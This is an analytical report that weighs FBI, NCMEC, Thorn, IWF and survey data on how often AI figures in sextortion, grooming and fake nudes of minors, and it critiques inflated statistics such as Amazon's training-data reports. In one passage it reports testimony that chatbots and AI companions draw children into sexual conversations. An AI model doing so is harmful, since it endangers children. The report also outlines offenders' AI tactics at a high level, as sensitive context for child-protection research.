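- Investment fraud, in which AI produces thousands of different conversations with potential victims, and fake videos show celebrities recommending the investment.

Minors filed only 544 complaints in these four categories in 2025, including those that did not involve AI. That was 4 percent of all complaints from minors.

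The focus on fraud makes sense financially, since the four categories account for 78 percent of losses in AI Related complaints. But by number of complaints, extortion ranked second, behind investment fraud, with 1,764, and harassment ranked fifth, with 763. The FBI lists both in a table but doesn't describe how AI was involved.

The 2025 report was the FBI's first to give losses from AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI's tables have no 2024 figure, so they don't show whether AI came up more often in minors' complaints in 2025 than in 2024.

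No news outlet appears to have reported that the FBI blamed AI for the rise among minors. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) put AI in its headline but didn't mention it when describing sextortion. A Fast Company article that Blizine reposted quotes the FBI's three drivers and doesn't add AI to them. Readers who saw only headlines could still connect the two, because AI featured prominently in the coverage. The FBI's announcement, which HSToday carried, described AI-related complaints as among the costliest. If AI were a crime type, the $893 million lost in those complaints would rank it sixth by losses.

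### How often minors mentioned AI

The table compares the 355 AI Related complaints from minors with those from other groups, using shares calculated from the FBI's totals.

| Group | AI Related complaints | Share of the group's complaints | AI Related losses | Share of the group's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All complainants | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893,346,472 | 4.3% |
| Aged 17 or younger | 355 | 2.7% | $126,391 | 1.0% |
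| Aged 60 or over | 3,143 | 1.6% | $352,496,231 | 4.5% |
| Crimes Against Children, any age | 214 | 3.0% | $9,866 | 0.1% |

Minors mentioned AI slightly more often than the average complainant. The kinds of crime they reported don't explain the difference. If they had mentioned AI at the all-ages rate for each crime type, about 275 of their complaints would have had the AI descriptor, fewer than actually did. They may encounter AI more often than adults do, or be quicker to suspect it.

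Minors account for only 0.01 percent of all AI Related losses. Investment fraud makes up 71 percent of those losses, at an average of about $145,000 per complaint, and few children have that much to invest. The loss figures are therefore almost no help in understanding how offenders use AI in sexual crimes.

The complaint counts better support the argument that AI is a small part of what minors report. More than 97 percent of minors' complaints don't mention it. Even if all of minors' 355 AI Related complaints had been about extortion, 93 percent of their extortion complaints would still not mention AI. The share is also low for sexual offences. Only 214 Crimes Against Children complaints from people of all ages mention AI, so at most 4 percent of the 5,200 from minors can mention it. At least 141 of the 355 must therefore have been about something else, such as fraud or a hacked account.

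AI-related complaints can't account for much of the rise either. If minors' complaints doubled from about 6,500 in 2024, the 355 that mentioned AI make up at most 5 percent of the increase, even if no minor had mentioned AI the year before. If minors' complaints rose by 40 percent, the lower of the two adjusted estimates for people under 20, the share is at most about 9 percent.

### A reference to AI doesn't mean the offender used it

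These figures count references to AI, which a complaint can contain even if the offender never used AI. If a girl asked a chatbot how to get a picture taken down and mentioned this in her complaint, the complaint would fit the FBI's definition. So would a complaint from a boy who lost his savings to an "AI trading bot" that was really a website showing invented profits. Investment fraud has the highest rate of AI references of any crime type, at 6 percent, and scams that merely advertise AI may be part of the reason.

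The FBI isn't consistent about this distinction. It titles its table "AI References" and refers to romance scams with a "likely AI-nexus", but it also says businesses lost more than $30 million to email scams "involving AI". That figure is the total for business email compromise complaints with the AI Related descriptor.

The descriptor can also miss cases in which the victim noticed that something was fake. A boy might write that someone put his face on a pornographic picture, without using the words "AI" or "deepfake". The FBI doesn't say whether that would count as a reference to AI, or whether analysts look for references themselves or use software to search for keywords.

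The table of AI references by crime type is also incomplete. Its counts add up to 13,496, so 8,868 AI Related complaints, or 40 percent, don't appear under any type. They should, because the FBI's rules require a complaint to have a crime type before it can have a descriptor. The table shows AI references in 2 percent of extortion complaints and 3.5 percent of harassment complaints, but both shares could be higher if many of the missing complaints belong in those categories.

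### What a victim can notice

The FBI compares the $632 million in AI Related investment losses with more than $8 billion in investment losses overall, and concludes that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved in scams". The comparison doesn't show that, because the gap would be just as large if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI. But it is reasonable to think that many victims can't tell when AI is involved, since a fluent message looks the same whether a person or AI wrote it.

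Sextortion differs because the victim usually knows whether a picture is real. The 16-year-old boy in the earlier example had sent a real nude, so his blackmailer didn't need AI to make one. If the blackmailer had instead turned a beach photo from the boy's Instagram into a nude, the boy would have known it was fake. He would also have had a good reason to say so in his complaint, to show that he had never sent such a picture.

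The AI Related count should therefore include many of the complaints about fake nudes, but not those that describe the fake without mentioning AI. It also can't include threats where the blackmailer never shows the picture and the victim doesn't know how he got it or whether it exists.

A victim is much less likely to notice AI in the conversation before the threat. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), a public notice that the AI chapter links to, lists 17 ways criminals use such tools. Criminals use AI to create photos for fake profiles and to write messages faster, so they can reach more people. AI translation helps foreign criminals avoid grammar and spelling mistakes when they target Americans. Some criminals send AI-generated photos or videos in private chats to convince victims that they are talking to a real person.

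The notice is about financial fraud and doesn't mention children. Only one of its 17 examples concerns sextortion, and it involves making pornographic photos of a victim to demand payment. But a man in Lagos posing as an American schoolgirl needs much the same things as a romance scammer. He needs photos of her and has to write as she would, and perhaps send a nude first. If AI helped him do all this well, the boy would think he had met a girl online and wouldn't know to mention AI in his complaint.

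The count of minors' complaints that mentioned AI is reasonable evidence that few minors complained to IC3 about AI-generated nudes, but almost no evidence about how often AI helped offenders deceive them. If offenders used AI to write messages in half of the 5,151 extortion cases that minors reported, almost 2,600 victims would have read those messages. It would not be surprising that at most 355 of them mentioned AI, because most would have had no way to know it was used.

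AI use can also go unreported in grooming cases. In Denver7's *FBI warning parents cases of criminals using AI to illegally engage*, Eric Burns, an FBI agent in Colorado, said the FBI had seen some adults use AI voices to sound like children on gaming platforms. A child who believes the voice is real won't report it as AI. Burns didn't say how often offenders use this tactic.

Some relevant cases go to NCMEC instead of IC3, and NCMEC counts its 1.5 million AI-linked reports very differently from how IC3 counts complaints.

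### Earlier warnings about AI and minors

The FBI had been warning about AI and minors for almost three years before it published the 2025 report. It issued the first warning, *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content*, on 5 June 2023. Offenders were turning ordinary photos and videos of victims, including minors, into realistic sexual images. They took the material from social media, asked victims for it or recorded it during video chats.

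By April 2023 the FBI had seen an "uptick" in sextortion victims reporting such fakes. Offenders typically demanded money or real sexual images. A child who sends a real image gives the offender material for further threats. If the child complains to IC3 only after that, the complaint might describe the real image and leave out the fake one used in the first threat.

The FBI gave no figures for the uptick. The warning shows that this form of sextortion existed well before 2025, so it could explain a rise in 2025 only if it became more common that year.

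IC3's March 2024 notice on AI-generated CSAM described a child psychiatrist in North Carolina who used a web-based AI application to alter pictures of clothed minors. A court sentenced him to 40 years in prison for that and for sexually exploiting a minor. The notice also said teenagers had used AI to make classmates appear nude in ordinary photos.

Neither example has to involve a threat, and the children in the pictures may never find out about them, so they may never complain to IC3. The FBI noted in 2023 that many victims learned of altered images only when someone else told them. A girl who learns that a classmate has made such a picture of her might file a complaint that IC3 classes as harassment. That would fit with AI coming up more often in harassment complaints than in extortion complaints, but those figures cover all ages.

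### What FBI officials have said since

FBI Director Kash Patel made the strongest claim about AI at a Senate hearing in September 2025, seven months before the annual report. The Office of Senator Katie Britt's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Questions FBI Director Kash Patel on Political Violence* (2025) quotes him as saying sextortion was a problem "we are seeing explode on generative AI". He then referred to "a 1,325% increase in generative AI, leading to sextortion and child sexual abuse".

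An increase of 1,325 percent means that something became about 14 times as common, but Patel didn't say what, over what period or from what starting point. It could mean growth from 100 cases to 1,425 or from 10,000 to 142,500. As he worded it, the figure also describes an increase in generative AI, not in sextortion. He attributed the figure to "they", which may mean technology companies or NCMEC. Coffren (2025), the NCMEC official AP interviewed about encrypted chats, told senators in December 2025 that NCMEC had seen "dramatic increases in new forms of exploitation", and she listed the emergence of generative AI among them.

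Derek Hackert, an FBI agent in Texas, was more cautious. Hoodline's *AI sextortion creeps are targeting El Paso boys online, FBI warns parents* (2025) quotes him as telling a local television station that "AI itself is not the threat" but that criminals can use it to "enable and enhance crimes". He said AI let scammers fabricate convincing images or claim that they already had compromising ones. Many of the victims were aged 14 to 17.

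Patel (2026) returned to the subject in *Statement of Kash Patel*, his written testimony on the FBI's budget in May, a month after the bureau published its annual report. He listed AI-generated content alongside financial sextortion and sadistic online exploitation as threats that were bringing in "a host of new actors" around the world. He asked for 33 more positions for work on crimes against children and human trafficking, partly to keep up with new technology. The FBI had a reason to emphasise new threats in a request for money, and Patel gave no figures for how many offenders used AI. He also listed AI-generated content separately from sextortion without saying how far the two overlap.

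News coverage of the FBI's August 2026 warning about stolen intimate images did not list AI among the criminals' tactics. According to SC Media's *FBI warns of rising sextortion attacks targeting social media users* (2026), criminals were getting into the accounts of adults and children by using leaked passwords and fake login pages, or by posing as a social network's customer service. AI could help them write a more convincing email, but they don't need it to create nude pictures when they steal real ones.

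## The case that AI is making these crimes worse

Child-protection organisations give AI a far larger role in crimes against minors than the FBI did in its annual report. They argue that, with AI, a blackmailer no longer needs to get a nude picture from a child before threatening to share one.

Coffren (2025) told senators in *Protecting Our Children Online Against the Evolving Offender* that offenders make fake nudes from ordinary photos, a tactic the FBI had warned about in 2023. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline, said in Axios' *AI's darkest turn* that offenders were sending these fakes to children who had never spoken to them or shared a picture, with the message "No one is going to believe this isn't you."

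If this is common, the usual safety advice is no longer enough. Telling children never to send nude pictures doesn't protect them from fakes made from ordinary photos, such as a school team photo. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, when a child refuses to send pictures, some offenders make a fake and use it to demand real ones.

At least one teenager has died after someone blackmailed him with AI-generated nudes, CBS News reported in May 2025. Coffren cited the case in her testimony. Other deaths involving AI may look like ordinary sextortion cases, because a family that finds the messages would still have to work out that the pictures were fake.

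NCMEC also says that blackmail has become faster. McNulty told Axios that her staff noticed the change in late 2023. Exchanges that used to last days or even years could now be over in hours.

It is less clear that AI caused this. Thorn and NCMEC's *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024) dates the current wave of financial sextortion to the beginning of 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The researchers also found offenders sending different victims the same threats, word for word. That suggests people were copying a shared script, since a chatbot would be more likely to vary the wording. The data end in August 2023, though, and offenders may have changed their methods since.

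NCMEC warns that groomers can use AI to create fake accounts and talk to children through them, but it doesn't estimate how many do. Coffren also described a newer problem, in which chatbots and AI companions themselves draw children into sexual conversations. These conversations may involve no human offender, so they don't fit easily into any of the FBI's three drivers.

### What the 1.5 million reports contain

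NCMEC's most widely quoted figure is the 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI that it received in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. The table uses the breakdown NCMEC published in March 2026.

| What the report involved | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Possible CSAM that Amazon found in AI training data | About 1.1 million |
| Other CSAM that companies found in AI training data | More than 12,000 |
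| Users making or possessing AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Users trying to make AI-generated CSAM | More than 30,000 |
| Users altering existing CSAM with AI | More than 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based grooming | More than 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell how AI was involved | More than 133,000 |

These rows add up to about 1.43 million, some 70,000 short of the total. NCMEC's page about generative AI at first used the same figure of 133,000 for reports with too little information, but NCMEC now counts more than 200,000 of them, which roughly closes the gap.

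Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web before training its AI models on them, and reported 1,098,047 possible matches with known CSAM. The planned training was the only link to AI, so these reports have almost nothing to do with how offenders use AI.

Most of the files weren't CSAM either. Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley in April that human reviewers had found 99.6 percent of the matches to be false positives. The reviewers confirmed 4,376, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. NCMEC had already told Grassley that police couldn't act on any of the reports, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) notes that Amazon now has people check such matches before it reports them.

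Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traced the misunderstanding, which lasted for months, partly to a box marked "Generative AI" on NCMEC's reporting form. Companies tick it for an AI-generated picture, but also for a user's text request or for an old abuse image in training data. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports, none of which involved an AI-generated image. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was working on a more detailed form, but that Amazon had chosen to give almost no detail.

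The 1,325 percent increase that FBI Director Kash Patel linked to sextortion in September 2025 also seems to come from an earlier NCMEC figure. Coffren gave the same percentage for the growth in AI-linked reports of all kinds, not just sextortion, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Amazon's AI division sent 30,759 reports in 2024, according to Pfefferkorn. If the company marked them all as AI-linked, they made up almost half of that year's total.

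### What is left without Amazon

More than 400,000 AI-linked reports remain for 2025, about six times the total for 2024. Some of that growth comes from AI companies monitoring their users more closely. Coffren attributed part of the increase in early 2025 to a handful of companies that had begun screening for known CSAM. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sent more than 135,000 reports in 2025, and OpenAI sent about 75,000 in the first half of the year. If most of these reports were linked to AI, the two companies account for around half of the remaining reports.

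The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds and removes CSAM, counts the images and videos its own analysts identify. *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026) gives 8,029 AI-generated images and videos for 2025, up 14 percent, a much smaller rise than the sixfold increase in reports. The IWF's total depends on where its analysts look, so it could miss growth on private services, but six times as many reports doesn't necessarily mean six times as much material.

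The remaining evidence still shows serious harm. More than 182,000 reports involved people making, possessing or trying to make AI-generated CSAM. About 80 percent of these concerned existing abuse images, so many of the children in them had suffered abuse before someone used AI to create more. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders depicted in AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and in many of these cases the offender had direct access to the child.

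Companies also appear to miss a lot of AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025 NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them had marked only about 11,000.

Most of this is a different crime from the ones the FBI blamed for the rise. Sextortion, grooming and cyberbullying all involve someone approaching or targeting a child, while a man who alters an old abuse image at home may never contact one. The category that includes chat-based grooming has just over 3,000 reports, compared with 1.4 million reports of online enticement.

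AI may play a part in more than 0.2 percent of enticement cases. NCMEC sorts AI-linked reports by how someone used the technology, so a fake nude made for blackmail could appear under making CSAM. It could also be among the 200,000 reports with too little information.

In June 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked NCMEC for the missing breakdown (Ossoff, 2026). He wanted to know how many AI-linked reports concerned enticement, including financial sextortion, and how many of those sent to Georgia police involved schools. The figures he and NCMEC presented the following month covered only AI-generated CSAM in Georgia. His office's *Sen. Ossoff Investigating the Risks to Children from AI* lists 202 reports for 2025 and 448 for the first three months of 2026.

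Better reporting may explain part of this apparent ninefold increase in the monthly rate. NCMEC can't refer a report to Georgia's police if the company hasn't provided a location. More than half of xAI's reports in 2025 lacked enough information to establish one, and NCMEC said the company's reports had improved significantly in early 2026.

### Childlight's analysis

Childlight, a research institute at the University of Edinburgh, uses NCMEC's figures in its own index of child sexual exploitation. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) says the institute calculated a rise of more than 8,400 percent since 2023. But Childlight cautions that reporting practices can make such figures look like a surge in AI-generated CSAM. It recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered pictures of real children and mixtures of the two.

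Childlight's *Into the Light Index* (Stevenson, Krzeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) combines surveys from around the world and estimates that nearly one in ten children face sexual extortion before turning 18. The foreword warns that AI is speeding up the creation and spread of abuse material, but the estimate doesn't separate extortion that involved AI from extortion that didn't. The researchers also found far fewer representative surveys on sexual extortion than on unwanted sexual messages.

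Some of the public discussion goes further than this evidence. Fry's *Millions of children face sexual violence as AI deepfakes drive surge in new cases* links a surge in AI-generated material to Childlight's latest data. The article's main figures are for children who had been raped or sexually assaulted by the age of 18, including about five million in western Europe. Fake images can't explain those figures, which cover whole childhoods and mostly concern physical abuse.

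### How often sextortion involves a fake picture

Thorn and NCMEC published the most detailed study of this question in June 2024. Researchers took all the reports NCMEC had received in four two-week periods a year between 2020 and 2023, more than 15 million, and picked out those about sextortion, finding 4,366 for 2022 alone. They then read the descriptions and chat logs to see how offenders had obtained the pictures.

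Only 31 percent of the sextortion reports contained information about how the offender got the pictures. In 82 percent of those, the child appeared to have sent pictures in exchange for the offender's, and 6 percent mentioned hacking. In 11 percent, the child hadn't sent a sexual picture and the offender used one that was fake in some way.

Most of those fakes didn't involve AI. Typically, the offender took an ordinary photo of the child's face and put it next to a nude photo of someone else whose face wasn't visible, then claimed that the child had sent both. Edited and AI-generated pictures together must therefore have appeared in fewer than 6 percent of the reports that explained where the picture came from, and in fewer than 2 percent of all the sextortion reports.

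Even those shares may be slightly too high, because some children may say a picture is fake when they are ashamed of having sent it. But the last reports in the study date from August 2023, two months after the FBI first warned about AI-generated fakes, and making a convincing fake has become much easier since then.

NCMEC's only newer count covers the first half of 2025, when members of the public sent it 75 reports of financial sextortion that involved AI. That is 0.3 percent of the 23,593 financial sextortion reports NCMEC received from all sources in that period.

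That comparison is unfair to NCMEC's argument, because companies sent most of the 23,593 reports and may not have known whether a picture was real. A better comparison is with the roughly 5,700 reports that NCMEC received from victims themselves in 2025. If half of those arrived by the end of June, the 75 equal about 2.6 percent of that half. The true share among victims of financial sextortion could be several times higher, because the 5,700 cover every kind of exploitation, or lower if parents sent many of the 75.

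When NCMEC announced its full-year sextortion figures in June 2026, it didn't mention AI.

### Fake pictures reported by British children

Figures from Britain suggest that fakes are more common, at least among children who want a picture taken down. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the children's helpline Childline run Report Remove, a service for under-18s who fear that a nude picture of them is online or soon will be. The IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online 'sextortion' as charity warns of a record year* puts the number of reports in 2025 at 1,894, up 66 percent.

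Children believed that someone had faked the picture in 397 reports in 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. That was 21 percent of all reports. Another 420 followed in the first six months of 2026, more than twice the 2025 rate. These figures include other kinds of digital manipulation as well as AI, according to Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves say* (2026).

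The IWF also counted 394 sextortion reports in 2025, almost the same number, but these may involve largely different children. The IWF's *Children in UK report online sextortion attempts in record numbers* (2026) describes them as attempts to blackmail children who had sent sexual images. Boys aged 14 to 17 made up 98 percent of the victims. If most cases fit that description, the children reporting fakes were mainly dealing with something other than a stranger demanding money, such as a classmate sharing a picture.

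### Fake nudes at school

Coffren told senators that NCMEC knew of incidents at schools in more than a dozen states. Often one student had used AI to turn ordinary photos of another into nudes, which then spread among their classmates.

If a boy uses AI to make a sexual picture of a 14-year-old girl and sends it to six friends, the messaging app may not detect it. Automatic detection works best on pictures that NCMEC has already catalogued, and this one would be new. If the AI company screens its users' requests, it may report the boy, and NCMEC would probably classify the report as one about making CSAM or trying to make it. The girl's parents would most likely go to the school, and perhaps to the local police. They could also ask platforms to remove the picture under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law passed in May 2025. The FBI's figures would include the case only if someone also complained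 to IC3.

Surveys can reach victims like her who never file a report. Thorn questioned 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in September and October 2024. One in 17, or about 70, said they had been targets of fake nudes (Banerji, 2025), and one in eight knew someone who had been a target.

The second figure is a weaker guide to the number of victims, though it sounds more alarming. After one incident in a school of 1,000 pupils, hundreds may know the girl in the picture. The same limitation applies to the finding, cited by Common Sense Media (2026), that one in ten children aged 9 to 17 knew someone who had used AI to make nudes of other children.

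Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that studies children's use of technology, asked teenagers about AI-generated sexual content in a more recent survey. Fowler's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes* reports that 44 percent had seen sexual content they believed was AI-generated. Nearly a quarter of those, or about one in ten of all the teenagers surveyed, said it showed them or someone they knew. CSBA's *New survey highlights teen struggles with AI-generated sexually explicit material*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports that 11 percent of boys and 4 percent of girls had made AI pornography, some of which may not have depicted real people.

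Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens* describes a George Mason University survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 18. More than a third said someone had used AI to make sexual images of them without their consent, about six times the share in Thorn's survey. Fakes probably became more common between the two surveys, but a sixfold rise would be extraordinary, so differences in the questions or participants more likely explain much of the gap.

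None of these surveys shows a trend over several years. The best hint of one comes from a sexual-violence hotline run by the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network. Stefan Turkheimer of the network said that many more children were getting in touch about fake nudes (*More than 1 in 10 students say they know of peers who...*, Los Angeles Times, 2024), but he was also talking about real pictures shared without permission.

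### Can the FBI's figure and the warnings both be right?

AI came up in 2.7 percent of minors' complaints to the FBI in 2025. The other figures differ partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints from minors that mention AI | 2025 | 355, or 2.7% |
| Thorn and NCMEC | Sextortion reports with a fake picture of any kind | 2020–2023 | 11% of those that explained where the picture came from |
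| Coffren | Public reports of financial sextortion involving AI | Jan–Jun 2025 | 75 |
| NCMEC | Reports with any link to AI, without Amazon's | 2025 | More than 400,000, or about 2% of all reports |
| CADE | Reports from British children who believed a picture was fake | 2025 | 397, or 21% |
| Banerji | Young people who said they had been targets of fake nudes | Autumn 2024 | About 6% |

For sextortion by strangers, the FBI's figures, the Thorn and NCMEC study and the 75 public reports all suggest that AI-generated pictures appear in a small minority of the cases victims report. NCMEC's warning can still be right even if the tactic is uncommon, because the tactic exists, can lead to deaths and may be spreading.

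The surveys are harder to reconcile with the FBI's figure. Most victims of online crime never complain to IC3, so it helps to compare the ratio of fake nudes to sextortion within each source. In Thorn's surveys, about 6 percent of young people had been targets of fake nudes and 20 percent of teenagers had experienced sextortion, a ratio of about three to ten. Minors filed an estimated 4,450 sextortion complaints with IC3 and at most 355 about fake nudes, a ratio of less than one to ten. Relative to sextortion, fake nudes are therefore at least three or four times rarer in the FBI's data than in the surveys.

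Much of that difference probably comes from cases in which a classmate made the picture. A girl in that situation can complain to her school and may never have received a demand, so she has less reason to contact the FBI than a boy whom a stranger is blackmailing. Wording may also matter, since the AI Related label depends on a reference to AI, and Thorn (2025) found that only 31 percent of teenagers had heard the term "deepfake nudes".

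The 355 may also include victims whose cases involved AI only because they asked a chatbot for help. In its latest annual survey, Thorn found that 15 percent of children who had a sexual interaction online asked an AI tool for advice afterwards.

The gap is larger with the British figures. If 21 percent of the 5,200 Crimes Against Children complaints from minors had involved fakes, that would be almost 1,100 complaints, but at most 214 mentioned AI. Report Remove is for children worried about a picture, while many people come to IC3 because someone is demanding money, so Report Remove would be expected to receive a higher share of fakes. The British count also includes pictures edited without AI. It is impossible to tell whether these differences explain a fivefold gap without knowing how many of the 397 children were also being blackmailed.

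No source measures how often offenders use AI to write messages or create the person a child believes they are talking to. Even a platform that reports a conversation may not know whether a person or an AI wrote the messages. The figures in the table are consistent with AI being involved in 5 percent of sextortion and grooming conversations or in most of them.
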